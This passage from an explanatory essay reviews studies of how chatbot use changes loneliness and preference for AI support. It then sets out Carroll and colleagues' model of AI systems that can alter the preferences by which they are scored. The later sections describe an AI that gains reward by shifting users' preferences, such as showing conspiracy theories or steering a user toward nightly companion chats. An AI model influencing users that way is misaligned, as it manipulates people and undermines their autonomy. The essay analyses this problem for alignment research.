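Researchers from OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology ran a much larger trial, reported in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025). They asked people to talk to ChatGPT, running on GPT-4o, for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to use text, a neutral voice or an expressive voice, and to discuss personal matters (such as what they were most grateful for), impersonal ones (such as how history had shaped technology) or whatever they liked. The final analysis included 981 of the 2,539 people who enrolled (39%).

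By the end of the study, people were very slightly less lonely and spent slightly less time socialising. Every group used the chatbot, so the season or the holidays could explain both changes. Comparisons between the groups are more informative. The table gives the coefficients from the statistical model, where a positive number means more loneliness, dependence or problematic use.

| Comparison | Loneliness | Emotional dependence on AI | Problematic use of AI |
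|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral voice instead of text | −0.04 | −0.07 | −0.03 |
| Expressive voice instead of text | −0.03 | −0.11 | −0.04 |
| Personal topics instead of free choice | +0.03 | −0.06 | −0.03 |
| Longer daily use | +0.03 | +0.10 | +0.04 |

The loneliness scale runs from 1 to 4 and the other two run from 1 to 5. Guingrich and Graziano also call the trial's effects small. The last row shows only a correlation, because nobody was told to chat for longer than anyone else, and lonely people may chat more.

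The other rows are less secure than a randomised comparison usually is. They adjust for how long people chatted, which depended on the group they were in. People with the expressive voice averaged 6.2 minutes a day, and people with text averaged 4.4. The adjustment therefore treats a text user and a voice user who both chat for six minutes as alike, though the text user may be keener on chatbots. Fang and colleagues also first measured dependence and problematic use after a week of chatting, so the study misses any change during that week.

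An average of 5.3 minutes a day comes to about two and a half hours over the month. That is barely longer than Maya's session with the researcher, and far less than the 40 hours or more that Hall estimated for a casual friendship.

### What the same people came to prefer

Those two and a half hours still affected what people said they wanted. Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, analysed a different set of answers from the same 981 people. Before and after the month, people said whether they would choose a chatbot, a human or both for talking about personal issues. The share choosing a chatbot rose from 25.4% to 31.9%, and the share choosing a human fell from 82.1% to 76.5%. The changes depended on what people had talked about:

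| Topics during the month | Would choose a chatbot | Would choose a human |
|---|---|---|
| Personal | 31.6% → 43.2% | 82.6% → 72.3% |
| Free choice | 24.9% → 34.4% | 80.5% → 75.1% |
| Impersonal | 20.2% → 19.0% | 83.1% → 81.6% |

The impersonal group is a useful comparison because it also spent a month with ChatGPT. Relative to that group, the share of the personal group who would choose a chatbot rose by nearly 13 percentage points:

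(43.2 − 31.6) − (19.0 − 20.2) = 12.8

Before the month began, however, 31.6% of the personal group already chose a chatbot, compared with 20.2% of the impersonal group. If the groups were about the same size, chance would produce a gap this large much less than one time in a hundred. The people left in each group after so many exclusions may have differed from the start. Shi and colleagues adjusted for people's first answers, which helps, but people who were already more open to AI might also have warmed to it faster.

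The trial recorded what people said they would do but didn't track whom they later turned to. It also provides no evidence that the new preference was better for them. People assigned personal topics ended the month slightly lonelier than those who could choose any topic, and were at least as willing to discuss personal issues with a chatbot.

In two shorter experiments, Shi and colleagues asked people whether they would rather discuss a recent emotional experience with an AI or with another participant, then randomly assigned them to talk to one or the other for five minutes. Afterwards, 70% of those who had talked to an AI said they would choose an AI next time, compared with 46% of those who had talked to a person.

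Most of the gap between the groups came from people warming to human strangers after talking to one. In the first group, 68% had chosen the AI before talking to one for five minutes, and that share hardly moved afterwards. In the second group, the share choosing the AI fell from 62% to 46% after people talked to a stranger. These changes are approximate because the "before" and "after" questions described the human slightly differently.

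People who talked to an AI found it more supportive than they had expected, by about 1 point on a seven-point scale, and those who talked to a stranger found the stranger less judgemental than they had feared. A change of preference that comes from correcting such mistakes looks like an improvement because it brings people closer to their informed preference.

Learning doesn't explain all the ratings, though. People rated the AI above a human listener only if they had initially wanted an AI. But when another language model scored the AI's replies for empathy, the scores did not differ between people who had wanted an AI and people who had wanted a person. So people with different starting preferences gave different ratings to conversations of similar quality.

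### A year with Character.AI

*Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) is the longest study, but it had no random assignment. It surveyed 1,182 American users of Character.AI, where people talk to chatbots that play fictional characters, partners or mentors. About a year later, 439 of them answered again. Typical users chatted for between ten minutes and an hour a day. Half an hour a day for a year is about 180 hours, close to Hall's figure for a good friendship.

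The survey measured well-being with six questions and also asked how heavily people used the chatbots, how much they confided in them and, in the second round, how much time they spent with other people in person. Those who used chatbots more heavily at the second survey spent less time with others, and those who spent less time with others had lower well-being. Multiplying the two associations, in standard deviations, gives the size of this indirect link:

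−0.17 × 0.14 = −0.02

This association is tiny, and its direction is uncertain because all three measurements come from the same survey. Chatbots may be crowding out friends, but people who have lost touch with their friends may also turn to chatbots. Chatbot use at the first survey had no detectable direct link with well-being a year later. In simulations, Zhang and colleagues found that the association weakened when they gave more weight to people's earlier use.

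Losing 63% of the sample adds to the doubt. Heavy users and people with higher well-being were less likely to come back, partly because many of the original participants had left the recruitment platform. The researchers adjusted for recorded differences, but the people who didn't return may have differed in other ways. Of those who returned, 108 had stopped using chatbots. Their reasons for stopping would be particularly useful for judging whether companionship had been worth having.

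The survey's closest measure of a preference was a question about whether people would be sorry if the chatbots were no longer available. On a scale from 1 to 7, the average answer was 4.97 in the first survey and 4.46 in the second, although the second average leaves out most of the original group. Even a steady average would be hard to interpret, since someone who values a companion and someone who can't stop using it would both be sorry to lose it.

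### Approval that comes from exposure

Suppose Maya moves to the new city, talks to an AI companion every evening and says after a year that she is glad she did. Her answer would be the same whichever of three things had happened. She may have discovered that the companion suits her, as people in the five-minute experiments discovered that an AI was more supportive than they had expected. Her tastes may have changed, so that a long call with an old friend now feels like hard work. Or she may have got into a habit and forgotten what her evenings used to be like.

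The same could be said of the apprenticeship, but a company can also adjust a companion to win her approval. In the month-long trial, people whose chatbot validated their feelings more often were more likely to prefer AI afterwards. This correlation doesn't show that the validation caused the preference, because people who bring more problems to a chatbot also get more sympathy from it.

### When an AI can change the reward function

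Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, put the problem of a system that can change people's preferences into mathematical form. Instead of being fixed, the reward function in their model depends on θ, the person's state of mind, which includes their preferences, beliefs and emotions. The system's actions can change θ as well as the outside world:

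Probability of what comes next: T(next situation, next θ | situation, θ, action)

Score given by a person in state θ: R_θ(situation, action, next situation)

The model is "normatively ambiguous" if no way of acting is best under every reward function the person could come to have.

In their main example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories. Bob as he is now scores the first one at −100, but it turns him into a believer, who scores each later one at +100. If doing nothing scores 0, three in a row are worth it by the scores Bob gives at the time:

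−100 + 100 + 100 = 100

The system should never have started, judging by Bob's original preferences. Carroll and colleagues point out that a different story with the same numbers can make the influence look welcome. If the first violin lesson is misery and the pupil loves every later one, most people would say the teacher did well to persist. We therefore can't tell from the scores alone which preferences to trust.

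Invented scores for Maya show how much depends on that choice. An assistant plans her evenings for three months. It can leave them alone, suggest a chat with a companion every Sunday, or suggest one every evening. The more she chats, the more she comes to like it:

| What the assistant does | Scored by her preferences at the start | Scored by her preferences at the time | Scored by her preferences in month three |
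|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves her evenings alone | 6 + 6 + 6 = **18** | 6 + 6 + 6 = 18 | 6 + 6 + 6 = 18 |
| Suggests a chat every Sunday | 5 + 5 + 5 = 15 | 5 + 7 + 8 = **20** | 8 + 8 + 8 = 24 |
| Suggests a chat every evening | 1 + 1 + 1 = 3 | 1 + 6 + 10 = 17 | 10 + 10 + 10 = **30** |

The best option differs from column to column. Carroll and colleagues argue that systems trained on clicks to recommend videos or posts come closest to using people's preferences at the time. They liken RLHF to the last column, because people usually judge an answer after reading it, when it may already have influenced them.

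Sticking to Maya's first preferences would not make the assistant safe. The paper adapts an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it won't make him happy. An assistant that follows this ambition encourages him until he becomes a poet, and keeps encouraging him after he finds that he hates it.

Another option is to score each month by the preferences Maya would have had without the assistant. Researchers could estimate these from a control group, such as the people who played word games instead of using Replika, but only as a group average. This method would also give the assistant no credit for helping her care about something she would never have discovered alone.

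The period over which a system tries to earn reward also matters. In a simplified version with two possible reward functions, Carroll and colleagues prove that a system maximising the scores people give at the time will change those people if it plans far enough ahead and the change raises the long-run average score. Suppose changing Maya lowers her score by 100 points once, then raises it by 1 point a day. A system that plans for a year will change her, while one that plans for a month will not. Training assistants on satisfaction over longer periods would help with bad advice but could therefore make this problem worse. Very short periods also have dangers, as Facebook's experiment with fewer filters showed.

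The paper compares eight rules for deciding whose scores count. The most cautious, called ParetoUD, allows the system to act only if every version of the person that could arise would score the result at least as high as doing nothing. At the start, Maya scores Sunday chats at 15 and being left alone at 18, so the assistant would have to leave her alone. Under the same rule, the violin teacher could not teach a pupil who expected to hate the lessons. The researchers conclude that every rule either encourages influence that people may not want or is too cautious to be useful. They remain cautiously optimistic, because people help each other in acceptable ways without having solved this problem.

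To apply any of these rules fully, a researcher would need to know how every possible version of Maya would score each option on a common scale, and how each action would change her from one version into another. The companion studies provide none of this information for any individual. At best, they show how the average answer to one question changed.

### Limits on regret and on influence

*Constructive Alignment* objects that ParetoUD would often recommend doing nothing. It treats influence on people's preferences as unavoidable and proposes limits on it. One limit, the reflective-endorsement constraint, concerns how people judge the result:

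D(what happened; θ at the end) ≤ ε

D measures the person's dissatisfaction with what happened, judged by her preferences at the end. It is high if she would rather have had a different course of events that was readily available. The system may act only if D stays at or below ε, the most dissatisfaction its designers will accept.

This constraint would rule out an assistant that left Maya wishing she had spent her evenings differently. But after chatting every evening, Maya now scores those evenings at 10 and may not want to change them, so D could be zero. D would also be zero if the assistant had left her alone, because that was the best option by her original preferences. The constraint therefore gives no basis for choosing between two courses of events that she would approve of.

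A second limit, on influence itself, is meant to catch such cases. It compares Maya's average preferences under the system with what they would have been under some baseline:

Influence at time t = distance(average θ with the system, average θ under the baseline)

The influence must stay below one limit at every moment, and its total over time must stay below another. The month-long ChatGPT trial gives a rough idea of how this might be measured. By day 28, personal conversations had changed the share of participants who would choose a chatbot by 12.8 percentage points compared with impersonal ones, though someone would still have to decide whether that is too much.

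Because this limit uses averages, it can miss some influence. If a system were equally likely to make Maya much more sociable or much more solitary, her average preferences might not change, and the formula would record no influence. The result also depends on the baseline. The paper suggests that in education the right comparison may be a human tutor. Anyone who taught Maya to love instrument making would have influenced her enormously compared with having no teacher, but an assistant that did the same might have had no unusual influence compared with a good master maker.

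*Constructive Alignment* adds a rule that a system should not increase factual errors in the beliefs that shape what people want. The rule would help distinguish between some of the possible reasons for Maya's approval. If she prefers the companion because it really is more patient than she expected, it has not misled her. But it has broken the rule, even if she is content, if she prefers it because it has let her believe that her old friends no longer want to hear from her.

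The paper is a sketch and does not settle how to find out whether someone endorses what happened, how much dissatisfaction or influence to allow, or which baseline to use. The result also depends on when the researcher asks. Maya might approve of her evenings after three months but regret them after six years, when she notices that nobody rings her any more.

A longer trial could fill some of these gaps. Researchers could randomly assign people to a companion or another evening activity for a year, and ask everyone to score both kinds of evening at the start and end. They could ask again after a month without the companion, when the habit might have weakened. At the start, they could also ask people which changes in themselves they would welcome. Maya might say she would like to become more confident with strangers but would hate to lose interest in her old friends. If she later lost interest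 in them and said she didn't mind, the researchers would at least know she had objected to this change beforehand.
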